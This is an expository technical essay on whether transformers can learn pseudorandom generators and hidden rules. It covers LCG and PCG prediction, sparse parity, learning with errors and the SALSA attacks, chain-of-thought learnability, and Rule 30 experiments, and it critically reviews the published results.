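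This happens because 4 divides 16. The last two binary digits of a number are its remainder modulo 4, and the next remainder depends only on the current one. The last two digits therefore form a smaller LCG with modulus 4, which must repeat within four steps. Likewise, if m is a power of two, the lowest k bits repeat within 2ᵏ steps.

An LCG runs through all m numbers before it repeats if it meets the three conditions of the Hull–Dobell theorem: the increment and the modulus m have no common factor, a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and a − 1 is divisible by 4 if m is.

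Anyone who suspects an LCG can break it with a little algebra. Subtracting each number from the next cancels c, so each difference equals a times the previous one, plus some multiple of m. The differences in the table are 11, −9, 3, −1 and −5. For any three consecutive differences, the product of the first and third must differ from the square of the second by a multiple of m. The three results are 11 × 3 − 81 = −48, 9 − 9 = 0 and −15 − 1 = −16. The largest number that divides all three is 16, which is the modulus. The multiplier must satisfy 11a ≡ −9 (mod 16), and a = 5 works because 55 = 64 − 9. The first two numbers in the table then give c = 13 − 5 × 2 = 3. Six numbers were enough to recover the whole rule, although some sequences need a few more.

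### Predicting sequences with unseen multipliers

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on LCG sequences without giving them the rule, then tested them on multipliers and increments absent from the training data. To predict such a sequence, a transformer has to infer what it needs from the numbers it has already read, with its weights fixed, which is called in-context learning.

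In the easier version of the task, every sequence had the same modulus. With a modulus of 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough. (An attention head is one of the units with which a layer gathers information from earlier positions.)

For moduli from 2¹⁶ to 2³², the researchers used two layers and wrote each number as a series of bytes, lowest first. They combined 1,024 multipliers with 1,024 increments and trained on one sequence of 512 numbers for each of the 1,048,576 pairs. At 2³², the best network reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs once it had read enough of a sequence, but only one of five training runs found a solution that reached 100% and stayed there.

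The network can't have memorised the test sequences. For a modulus of 2³², 2⁶¹ pairs of multiplier and increment give a full period, and the training data covered about one in two trillion of them.

The number of terms a network had to read before it reached 100% accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many terms.

### The method inside the network

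With a modulus of 2,048, the network's accuracy jumped when it had read 2, 4, 8, 16 numbers and so on, and stayed level between jumps. The generator modulo 16 shows why powers of two matter. Starting from the seed, every fourth number is 2, 6, 10, 14, or 0010, 0110, 1010, 1110 in binary. The last two digits stay the same while the first two count upwards. In general, numbers 2ᵏ steps apart have the same lowest k bits, so a predictor that looks back 2ᵏ steps can copy those bits. The remaining bits then follow a simpler pattern.

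Tao and colleagues found this method inside the network. They had given it each number as a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 6 and 10 have binary digits in common. Yet the strongest pattern in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, separated even numbers from odd ones. The next patterns grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 4, and weaker ones used higher powers of two. The attention head drew most heavily on the number 2ᵏ places back, where 2ᵏ was the largest power of two that fit within the sequence so far.

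The researchers then removed connections to see which ones mattered. When they kept only the strongest connection at each position, the network could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. Keeping the two strongest improved the copying, but the network still predicted the high bits poorly. It must therefore use its many weaker connections to other positions to calculate the high bits.

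If the modulus isn't a power of two, the same method works with its prime factors. For example, 7 modulo 12 can be represented by its remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3, which are 3 and 1. Networks trained on the modulus 7,776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, learned this kind of representation. In this sense they factorise the modulus, but the factors are small primes that shape every training sequence, so the result isn't evidence that a network could find the factors in Yudkowsky's list.

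### Sequences with an unseen modulus

In the harder version, the modulus also varied, and the networks were tested on moduli absent from training. They now needed at least three layers, and with fewer, their accuracy fell sharply.

The researchers examined a four-layer network that had not been trained on the moduli 1,800, 2,048 and 2,352. Different heads in its first layer sorted numbers by their remainders modulo different values, such as 3, 4 and 14. When the researchers disabled the head for 14, the network lost all ability to predict the base-7 digits of sequences with modulus 2,352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²), but it still predicted their base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance.

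Another head attended to the largest numbers in the sequence so far. Every number an LCG produces is below its modulus, so the largest one gives a rough estimate of the modulus. To test whether the network used this head to estimate the modulus, the researchers ran it on a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced the head's output with its output for modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads never had this effect.

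For the modulus 2,048, the head's estimate was closest to 2,033. Tao and colleagues hypothesize that later layers could correct it. The network can copy the lowest five bits, which suggests that the modulus is divisible by 32, and the multiple of 32 nearest to 2,033 is 64 × 32 = 2,048. Tao and colleagues don't know exactly how the network calculates the higher digits.

A larger network with six layers and 76 million parameters, trained on 32,768 different moduli, could handle unseen moduli up to 2¹⁶. The researchers used a lower standard here, measuring how many numbers the network needed as input to reach 60% accuracy, not 100%. The network also did better on moduli that were powers of two when they wrote the numbers in base 256, and on powers of three in base 243 (3⁵). Both bases put the repeating low digits in their own tokens.

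Some training sequences repeated within the network's context, the stretch of text it can read at once, so it could predict them by copying. Early in training, a six-layer network learned to do this. Much later, its accuracy rose suddenly on both sequences with longer cycles and sequences with unseen moduli. Networks trained only on sequences with short cycles never learned to predict unseen moduli.

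These experiments tested only sequences with a full period, which favours the method. If the modulus is prime, the Hull–Dobell conditions allow only a = 1, and the generator just adds c each time. A full-period sequence with any other a needs a modulus with a repeated prime factor, so its low digits repeat early.

### Permuted congruential generators

Designers of better generators try to remove these repeating bits. A permuted congruential generator, or PCG, updates its hidden state with an LCG but outputs only a scrambled part of that state. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, uses a PCG by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on small versions of this generator and related ones.

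Suppose the hidden state has 16 bits and is currently 10110010 01101001. The type of PCG that NumPy uses then does the following:

1. It shifts a copy of the state eight places to the right and combines it with the original by XOR. In the lower half, this combines 10110010 with 01101001 and gives 11011011.
2. It keeps these eight bits and discards the rest.
3. It reads the top three bits of the state, 101, as the number 5.
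4. It rotates the eight bits five places to the right, moving bits that drop off the end back to the front. The output is 11011110, or 222.

The lowest bit of the state still alternates between 0 and 1, but the XOR combines it with a bit whose pattern takes 512 steps to repeat. The rotation then moves the result to a position that depends on the top bits, so every output bit has the full period of 65,536. The output 222 could also come from 256 different states, because each possible upper half has exactly one lower half that produces it.

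PCGs are not cryptographic generators, but according to Tao and Barkeshli, they pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, with a 49-bit state, while plain LCGs need 88 bits.

### Hidden states and single bits

The researchers trained four-layer networks on a fixed modulus and again tested them on unseen multipliers and increments. With a 16-bit state, a network trained on a single type of PCG predicted almost perfectly after 128 outputs. Another network, trained on several types at once without labels, reached over 90% accuracy on each of them after 512 outputs. Its internal activity differed between PCGs and LCGs that only cut off the low bits after 64 outputs, and between all the types after 128.

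The researchers also tested how little of the state a network needs as input. They used LCGs with modulus 2¹⁶ and output only the top bit of each number, without the scrambling of a PCG. At the 256th output, the network predicted this bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The multiplier, increment and seed total 45 bits, so 256 single bits are in principle more than enough to identify them, though the network may not do so.

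For NumPy's type of PCG, Tao and Barkeshli increased the modulus from 2¹⁴ to 2²². The largest experiment used 52 million parameters and 5.4 billion training tokens. The number of outputs that a network had to read before it reached 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus:

| Modulus m | Half the square root of m | Output tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 128 | 128th | nearly 100% |
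| 2¹⁸ | 256 | 512th | 99.1% |
| 2²⁰ | 512 | 640th | 97.0% |
| 2²² | 1,024 | 1,279th | 92.6% |

Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two, so some of the repetition in the hidden state seems to remain after the scrambling. This repetition may also explain the square root, because two 16-bit states 128 steps apart share their lowest seven bits, almost the whole lower half. This explanation is a guess, since Tao and Barkeshli did not work out the network's full method.

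### Starting with smaller generators

At moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training from scratch failed within the 75,000 steps the researchers allowed. The loss hardly fell, and accuracy at the 640th output remained at about 4%. Longer training might have succeeded, but the researchers solved the problem with less compute by using a curriculum, which starts training on easier material.

Training started from the weights of a network that had already learned the modulus 2¹⁸. At first, 1% of the training sequences came from this smaller modulus, and that share fell to zero during training. With these changes, the network made progress immediately. Most of the benefit came from the earlier weights, but the mixed data also helped.

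The embeddings suggest why the earlier weights help. In a network trained on NumPy's type of PCG, the strongest pattern in the embeddings followed the number of zeros in each output, and the second followed the number of runs of zeros, counting the last bit as next to the first. A rotation changes neither number. In the example above, 11011011 and its rotation 11011110 both contain two zeros in two runs, and their embeddings fell in the same cluster. The same clusters appeared at larger moduli, so a network that has learned them on a small generator can reuse them on a larger one. They are only part of the representation, because the four strongest patterns together explain about 15% of the variation between embeddings.

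### Comparison with known attacks and with NumPy's generator

Tao and Barkeshli write that their networks go beyond published attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the modulus and the multiplier. They cite a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage on the full-size generator with a 128-bit state. The attack recovers the state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

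The networks had no access to the multiplier, so the claim is correct in that respect. But they trained on more than a million sequences from generators with the same modulus, and anyone who can produce such data already knows the modulus and the scrambling method. NumPy's standard multiplier is public too, so the assumption behind the 2020 attack is realistic. That attack works on full-size generators, while the network results only go up to 22 bits. At the smallest sizes, a computer could try every combination of multiplier, increment and seed.

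If the square-root law held up to a modulus of 2¹²⁸, a network would need to read 2⁶³ outputs of NumPy's generator, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, before it could predict with 90% accuracy. At a billion outputs per second, that would take 292 years. This is an extrapolation from measurements that end at a modulus of 2²², and a better method might need far fewer outputs.

The growth rate also depends on what counts as success. When Tao and Barkeshli required a network only to beat random guessing by a fixed factor, the context it needed grew roughly as the cube root of the modulus. But for 64-bit outputs, even a network a thousand times as accurate as guessing would be too inaccurate to be useful.

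### Imitating the Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister is another widely used generator, for example in MATLAB. It stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each. It computes each new number by applying shifts and XORs to parts of the numbers 227, 623 and 624 places back, then scrambles the result before outputting it.

An observer who has seen 624 complete outputs can reverse this scrambling, recover the internal state and calculate every later output, as Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard (2026) explain in *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis*. The calculation requires no machine learning. They also report a neural network with 100% accuracy, but they trained it on internal states, which an observer would first have to recover from the outputs.

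*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proved that a 17-layer transformer with a chain of thought can carry out the Mersenne Twister's steps. The proof constructs the network from the published algorithm, so it doesn't show that a network could learn the steps from the generator's outputs.

In their main experiment, a 12-layer network reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training data, which consisted of outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits. The data sets were tiny. The 8-bit sequences, for example, contained only 256 numbers. Each new number depends on three earlier ones, two of which lie more than 600 places back, outside any such sequence. The network therefore can't have used the recurrence on the 8-bit sequences and must have memorised the numbers.

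Li and Zeng also report a "prediction attack" with an accuracy of 70% to 80% on 8-bit and 12-bit outputs. This would be remarkable if the network had achieved it on new seeds, because a random guess at an 8-bit output is right only 0.4% of the time. But they say little about how they separated the test data from the training data. The paper is good evidence that transformers can imitate the known steps of the Mersenne Twister, but weak evidence that they can predict it from its outputs alone.

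### A procedure for a family of generators

The networks in the LCG and PCG experiments learned a procedure that works for a whole family of generators, rather than storing sequences. Their weights contain what the family has in common, such as the modulus or the way bits repeat, and they get what is particular to each sequence from the numbers they read. With a 16-bit PCG, training on 0.2% of the possible multiplier-increment pairs was enough for the network to predict sequences from the others. As Tao and Barkeshli added more pairs, accuracy early in the training sequences fell while accuracy on unseen sequences rose, as one would expect if the network was replacing memorised sequences with a general method.

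This procedure differs from running the generator. If an LCG has full period and its modulus is a known power of two, such as 2³², three numbers determine a and c, however large the modulus is. A network that worked out a and c by algebra could therefore predict the sequence from the fourth number on. The trained networks need more numbers as the modulus grows. That fits a method that relies on low bits repeating, and it is hard to explain if the networks solve for the multiplier.

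Inferring the rule may be harder when the low digits don't repeat early. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences modulo the prime 127, in which each number was a fixed combination of the two before it. Each sequence followed one of a small set of rules, and the network had to infer which. When the researchers introduced all the rules together, no network learned more than four. When they added rules one at a time, networks learned up to ten. If a label named the rule before each number, even a two-layer network could learn ten rules together. The prime modulus may partly explain the difficulty, but the training data also differed, since a network that sees only a few rules has less need for a general procedure than one that sees a thousand multipliers. The experiments don't separate these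 explanations.

Chen and colleagues also checked what the networks used to predict the next number. They replaced the beginning of a sequence with random numbers and followed it with a short stretch generated by one of two rules. The networks still predicted the next number with at least 98% accuracy, so they must have relied on the recent numbers rather than on memorized whole sequences.

But they did not always learn the rule that generated the data. Suppose each number is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20. From the fifth number on, each number also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back: 2 × 6 − 1 = 11 and 2 × 11 − 2 = 20. This shortcut uses two earlier numbers instead of three. Networks trained on recurrences with such shortcuts often learned the shortcut first, and some had trouble learning the original rule at all. They predicted the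 later numbers well but failed on the first ones, where the shortcut doesn't apply. When the researchers gave the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss, the networks' accuracy at every position was consistent with the original rule.

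## Can training find a rule that gives no partial credit?

The networks that learned LCGs could improve gradually, because each additional bit they copied lowered the loss. For some other rules, a predictor that knows most of the rule does no better than one that knows none of it, so training has almost nothing to guide it.

Training searches over possible rules and ends with a set of weights. A trained model may also have to search over hidden inputs each time it predicts. On the hash-first pairs, a model that had learned SHA-256 perfectly would still have to search for the text behind every new hash. With a pseudorandom function under one fixed key, the only hard part is finding the key during training. Hidden XOR rules are the simplest case of this second kind.

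### Three positions out of fifty

In a sparse parity problem, each example is a string of n random bits, labeled with the XOR of k of them. The k positions are the same in every example, and the learner has to find them. If they are 2, 3 and 5, for instance, the string 011010 has the label 1, because it has an odd number of 1s (three) at those positions.

For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible rules. Suppose the true positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Its prediction is right exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. Every other wrong guess is also right half the time. A predictor therefore has a loss of 1 bit per label whether it has found two of the three positions or none, and a loss of zero once it has found all three.

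The examples contain more than enough information to find the rule. Each label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong rule still fits is below one in a thousand. A program can test all 19,600 rules in a fraction of a second. It can also treat each example as a linear equation and find the positions by Gaussian elimination, which takes polynomial time even when k is large.

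### The limit on learning from averages

Neural networks don't solve equations in this way. Their training follows a gradient, which is an average over many examples. The statistical-query model describes learners of this kind. A learner in this model never sees individual examples and can only query the average of a bounded quantity calculated from the input and the label. Each answer has a small error.

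If the labels are +1 or −1, the average can depend on the hidden rule only through the correlation between some function of the input and the rule's labels. Different XOR rules are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations sum to at most 1 over all 19,600 rules. One query can therefore be sensitive to a few of the rules but not to most of them. The typical correlation is at most 1/140, since 140² = 19,600.

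If the answers have an error of 0.1, a query can detect at most 100 of the rules, because each one it detects uses up at least 0.01 of the total. The learner may need 196 queries to cover all the rules. For a fixed k, the number of queries grows as nᵏ. With ten hidden positions instead of three, there are 10.3 billion rules, and the learner would need about 100 million queries at the same error.

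Random sampling also causes errors. An average over B examples is typically off by about 1/√B, so a correlation of 1/140 can be detected only by averaging over roughly 20,000 examples or more. Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it combines individual equations exactly.

### Progress under a flat loss

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs for each configuration reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps, although the transformers and the smallest networks needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as the string length n raised to a power proportional to the number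 of hidden positions k, as the bound for statistical queries suggests.

In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Two findings suggest that this drop was not a lucky random guess, although it looks like one. Random guessing would be most likely to succeed at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's initial weights rather than on which examples it received.

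In an example with five bits, each bit is written as +1 or −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication, and the label is the product of bits 1 and 2. A single unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and all its weights start at 1. If training rewards agreement between the unit's output and the label, the average gradient is +3/16 for the weights of bits 1 and 2 and −1/16 for the other three. The first gradient therefore already separates the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones, even though one unit of this kind cannot compute an XOR.

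The difference is smaller for longer strings. In the case that Barak and colleagues analysed, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so measuring it takes around nᵏ⁻¹ examples. Training accumulates many of these small weight changes while the predictions remain at chance. In their experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during the flat part of the loss curve. They also proved that a simplified network spends nearly all of its training at an error of 49% or more.

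So the networks were making progress while the loss stayed flat, but slowly. The number of training steps grew faster with problem size on larger problems than on small ones, and widening the networks soon stopped speeding up learning. At best, gradient training comes near the limit for learners that use averages, and Gaussian elimination solves the same problem far more quickly.

Researchers now use sparse parity mostly as a standard test. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares training methods on it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 40-bit strings with three hidden positions to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can predict new ones. Barak and colleagues had already seen grokking on parities when they trained networks on a small, repeated set of examples.

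### Parity with noise

Gaussian elimination stops working if some labels are wrong. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The XOR of two labels is then wrong 18% of the time, and the XOR of 25 labels is right only 50.2% of the time. Elimination has to combine many equations, so its answers are almost pure noise.

This problem is called learning parity with noise. The BKW algorithm, named after Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, cancels whole blocks of positions at once so that it combines fewer equations. Lin and Vasudevan (2026) recount in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* that its running time and the number of examples it needs are both 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. When just k positions matter, researchers believe that the time must still grow as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic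 schemes depend on this belief.

A simple generator can produce such a problem. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and prints a symbol that depends on the current state. One such model could print 50 random bits while keeping a running XOR of the bits at three secret positions, then print that XOR, flipped 10% of the time, and start again. Its state only needs to record the position in the block, the latest bit and the running XOR, so about 200 states are enough.

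A predictor given the secret positions needs to store only one bit, the running XOR. It loses 0.469 bits on the last symbol of each block, compared with 1 bit for a predictor without them. Both lose 50 bits on the rest. Ignoring the rule therefore adds only about 1% to the total loss, and as the number of secret positions grows, finding the rule quickly becomes infeasible for any known method. Prediction is easy for anyone who has the model, so the obstacle is finding the rule, rather than tracking a large hidden state or doing a complicated calculation.

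### Learning with errors

Learning with errors, or LWE, replaces bits by numbers modulo q. The secret s is a list of n numbers. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

b = a · s + e (mod q)

where a · s is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and e is a small random error. For example, let q = 17, s = (1, 0, 0, 1) and a = (5, 12, 3, 9). Then a · s = 5 + 9 = 14, and an error of −1 gives b = 13. The task is to find s from many samples that share it. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, explain that no known algorithm, classical or quantum, solves the problem in polynomial time for suitable settings. Several encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers therefore rely on it or on close relatives, including ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber.

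LWE also gives no partial credit. A learner that knows only the first entry of the secret in the example can calculate the 5. But the missing 9 could equally well have been any number from 0 to 16, so every value of b remains equally likely.

The best-known attacks treat the samples as a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and look for unusually short vectors in it. This process, called lattice reduction, replaces the samples with combinations in which many entries of a are small. If the 9 were between −1 and 1 instead, a learner that knew only the first entry could guess b to within about 1, plus the error. Reduction thus restores some partial credit, but it also increases the error, because the errors of the combined samples add up.

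### The SALSA attacks

In 2022, researchers at Meta used LWE to test whether training could find a secret. Their attack, SALSA, trains a transformer to predict b from a, using examples that all share the same secret. Once the predictions are better than chance, the weights must contain information about the secret, which the attacker extracts by comparing pairs of predictions. If the secret consists of 0s and 1s, adding q/2 to one entry of a shifts b by q/2 when the corresponding secret entry is 1 and otherwise leaves b unchanged.

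*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) traces the later history. The first version of the attack used 2 million samples and recovered secrets of up to 128 entries, with only three nonzero. There are 341,376 such secrets of length 128, so an ordinary program could have tried them all. The second version, PICANTE (2023), added lattice reduction, which also made the attack more realistic because the attacker needs to intercept only 4n samples for a secret of length n and can combine them to generate millions of training samples. PICANTE recovered secrets with up to 60 nonzero entries out of 350. VERDE (2023) reached 63 out of 512, and FRESCA (2024) recovered some secrets with 1,024 entries.

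Lattice reduction shrinks some entries of a and leaves others as large as before. The researchers call the positions of the reduced entries "cool" and the other positions "cruel". Partial knowledge of the secret's entries in cruel positions is useless, and until 2026 the transformers could recover only secrets with at most three non-zero entries there.

Alfarano and colleagues raised this limit to eight, mainly by using more training data and showing the network the same samples many times. The table gives the largest number of non-zero entries in the secrets of 0s and 1s that they recovered. Cool & Cruel is a rival attack that tries the cruel entries by brute force.

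| Entries in the secret | Size of modulus | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier transformer attacks | Cool & Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 70 | 33 | not given |
| 512 | 28 bits | 12 | not given | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 75 | 63 | 60 |

The record is higher than the attack can usually reach, because a secret with many non-zero entries may happen to have few in cruel positions. For 256 entries and a 20-bit modulus, the new attack would recover 98% of secrets with 33 non-zero entries, compared with 33% for VERDE. It would recover only 38% of secrets with 70. The record of 75 non-zero entries comes from synthetic data made to resemble samples after lattice reduction. On samples that were actually reduced, the highest number in that setting was 70. Producing the reduced samples for all four settings took about 42 million hours of processor time.

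A test without lattice reduction shows more clearly what training itself can find. The secrets had 64 entries, and the samples included the usual errors. With three non-zero entries, a million samples were enough. With six, the network needed 50 million samples to find the rule, each repeated 20 times, for a total of a billion training examples. Only 75 million secrets of that kind exist, so a program could have found the right one with much less computation by testing each on a handful of samples.

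In the full attack, an ordinary program also does part of the search. The network ranks the cruel positions by how likely they are to be non-zero, and the program uses this ranking to generate 15,000 guesses. For each guess, it estimates the cool entries with a form of regression and tests the result. Repeating data reduced the number of guesses needed, but using larger networks did not. The researchers fitted the exact relationship to only one secret.

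How AI attacks compare with other methods depends on the setting. Saxena and colleagues report that AI attacks match or beat classical ones on certain weakened versions of LWE, but they count Cool & Cruel as an AI attack because it uses linear regression. Alfarano and colleagues treat it as a competing method without machine learning, and it matches the transformer in one of their two harder settings. All these attacks need sparse secrets, but in the version of Kyber that Saxena and colleagues describe, the secret's entries range from −3 to 3 and about two thirds are non-zero.

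Lin and Vasudevan proved that a relative of BKW solves LWE with small errors in time 2^O(n/ln ln n), using only slightly more than n samples. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, obtained similar bounds for scaled-up versions of seven schemes that NIST had considered. The advantage over exponential time grows slowly, because ln ln n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as n goes from a thousand to a million. Gao and colleagues say that their results do not reduce the security of the schemes at their current sizes.

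Gao and colleagues used OpenAI models to suggest ideas and draft derivations for that second proof. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice encryption, which it credits to its Claude models. According to the reviewers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, so it has no practical use. These models looked for algorithms by reasoning about the mathematics, as researchers do, whereas SALSA's transformer receives only samples and has to find the secret by adjusting its weights.

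### Learning from worked steps

A hidden XOR becomes much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose there are ten hidden positions among fifty bits, and each example gives the XOR of the first two, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. The learner must find the first pair among 1,225 candidates. Each later step adds one position, with at most 48 possibilities. That makes 1,581 candidates in total, compared with 10.3 billion if each example gives only the final label. The predictor has to predict each intermediate result separately, so learning the first one already lowers its loss.

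*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives a proof of this kind for transformers. At each step of the written chain, the correct value depends on two earlier ones. The gradient raises attention to those two values and lowers it for all the irrelevant input bits, so a single update is enough to learn every step of the chain.

Eran Malach argued in 2023 that much of the power of language models comes from the intermediate steps written out in their training data rather than from the transformer. His proof used very simple predictors and data that showed every step, but it allowed a different predictor for each step. In 2025, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues required the same predictor throughout, as in a real language model. Their construction could imitate any threshold circuit, but the number of steps grew exponentially with the circuit's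 depth.

Magen, Joshi and Vardi removed this exponential growth in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Their predictor is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each earlier value by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The output joins the sequence and the neuron runs again. For a circuit with s gates, the number of steps is proportional to s², whatever the circuit's depth.

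A circuit has a separate weight for each connection, but the neuron has only one weight for each distance back in the sequence. Magen and colleagues solve this by choosing the step at which each gate's result appears. If four results appear at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the gaps between pairs of results are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. These are all different, so every connection can have its own weight. The neuron outputs zeros at the steps in between.

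Such a neuron can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, if a fixed program first recodes the input. It is also easy to train on complete sequences. Each printed 0 or 1 shows whether a weighted sum of known values fell below the threshold, which is a linear condition on the weights. Standard methods solve large systems of such conditions efficiently.

Magen and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons from training data that contain only the inputs and final answers. Kearns and Valiant found the same kind of barrier for small circuits. The neuron and the function it computes are the same in both cases, and only the training data differ.

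The researchers also tried the method on photographs. A conventional network, trained on 45,000 labelled images, classified 72.2% of the test images correctly. They recorded all the network's internal values on 4,000 images as sequences, then trained a single neuron to reproduce them, which took about five minutes. The neuron classified 72.1% of the test images correctly and agreed with the original network on 99.5% of them. But the sequences listed every intermediate value in an order designed for the neuron, and no ordinary text is that complete.

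### How much text shows its working?

Magen and colleagues write that training corpora often contain worked solutions and derivations, but they give no figure. Examples include textbooks, answers on mathematics forums and logs of running programs. Many other texts report only a result, such as a sports score or a price, and few writers describe how they chose their next word.

Even a worked solution usually skips steps, and the effect on learning depends on how many. In the example with ten hidden positions, suppose the text gives only the XOR of the first five and then of all ten. The learner has to find five positions out of fifty and then five out of the remaining 45, which makes about 3.3 million candidates. That is far fewer than the 10.3 billion with no steps shown, but two thousand times as many as with every step shown. A language model may therefore learn a calculation from a textbook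 that explains it step by step, but fail to learn it from research papers that use it in one line.

Magen and colleagues note that developers train models on step-by-step solutions written by people or by stronger models. These solutions can supply steps that ordinary text leaves out, but only if somebody has a practical method to write down. Nobody has published one for inverting SHA-256.

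## How can one tell search from pattern learning?

A network that predicts its data well may be testing candidates for the hidden input each time it predicts, or it may have learned a regularity that gives the answer directly. Both methods can reach the same loss, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Finzi and colleagues designed two experiments around this difference. The obvious way to predict is to try every candidate in the first experiment and to count in the second.

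### Hidden cells in Rule 30

The experiments are a mathematical version of Sutskever's murder mystery. A program fills a row of 32 cells with random bits and applies four steps of Rule 30, the cellular automaton that transformers learned to run forwards. The network reads the starting row without its first h cells, then predicts the final row one cell at a time. The program computes the final row from the complete starting row, so it contains no method for inferring missing cells.

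A smaller case can be done by hand. One step of Rule 30 turns the ring 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 into 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1. If the first three cells are hidden, a predictor sees ? ? ? 0 1 0 0 1, and eight starting rows are possible. They differ only in the first four cells of their output:

| Hidden cells | First four output cells | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 0 1 | first cell |
| 001 | 1 1 1 0 | first cell |
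| 010 | 0 1 1 1 | third cell |
| 011 | 0 1 0 0 | never (correct) |
| 100 | 0 1 0 1 | fourth cell |
| 101 | 0 0 1 0 | second cell |
| 110 | 0 0 1 1 | second cell |
| 111 | 0 0 0 0 | second cell |

Six of the eight candidates begin with a 0, so the predictor gives the first 0 a probability of 6/8, for a loss of 0.415 bits. Three of those six continue with a 1, which adds 1 bit. Two of the remaining three continue with a 0, which adds 0.585 bits, and one of the last two ends with a 0, which adds 1 bit. The other four output cells add no loss, so the total is exactly 3 bits, one for each hidden cell.

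Finzi and colleagues hid h cells, with h ranging from zero to five. The loss always settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity, their measure of how much structure the network has learned, also rose with h. They say this is consistent with a network that runs all 2ʰ candidates for the hidden cells through Rule 30 and discards those that conflict with the output so far.

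### Other explanations for the exponential cost

Every network in this experiment had three layers and a width of 256, whatever the value of h. Each prediction therefore took about the same amount of computation with five hidden cells as with one, and only the amount of training grew. Exponential growth in training does not by itself show that a network searches. Hidden XOR rules also take exponentially more training as positions are added, yet a network that has learned one makes predictions without trying candidates. The growth for Rule 30 could likewise mean that the method is hard to find, whatever the method is.

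With five hidden cells, the networks had enough compute to test every candidate. Testing one takes 48 cell updates, so testing all 32 takes about 1,500. A network of this size has roughly 2.4 million parameters and performs nearly five million operations per token. An appendix to the paper assumes that compute stayed far below what enumeration would need, but this contradicts the main text's explanation and looks wrong for so few hidden cells.

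But the networks also had enough data to learn a table. Until the hidden cells are known, the output depends only on them and on twelve visible cells. The visible cells have 4,096 possible combinations, and including five hidden cells brings the total to 131,072 cases. Training used about 31 million examples, so each case came up more than 200 times on average. In the small example, a table could record that, with these visible cells, the outputs 1 0 0 are always followed by a 1. A network with such a table would have the same loss as one that tests candidates.

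Once the whole output is visible, one can work out the hidden cells without trying every candidate. In the small example, the fourth output cell is the opposite of the third hidden cell, which must therefore be 1. The third output cell then gives the second hidden cell, and the second output cell gives the first. Only the order of prediction prevents the network from using this shortcut, because it has to predict the early outputs before it receives the later ones.

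Even in that order, the number of combinations a predictor must track stops growing as more cells are hidden. After four steps, each output cell depends on nine neighbouring starting cells, so a predictor moving along the row only needs to track the 256 combinations of the latest eight. Hiding 20 cells would create about a million candidates, but the predictor would still track at most 256 combinations. To make prediction exponentially hard, the number of steps would have to increase along with h.

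The rise in epiplexity doesn't distinguish search from pattern learning either. An ordinary program that enumerates candidates is hardly longer for five hidden cells than for one, because it only repeats its loop more often. A transformer cannot run a loop within a forward pass, so it may need separate weights for separate candidates, but a growing table would also need more weights. Finzi and colleagues did not check whether the networks' internal activity represents the candidates.

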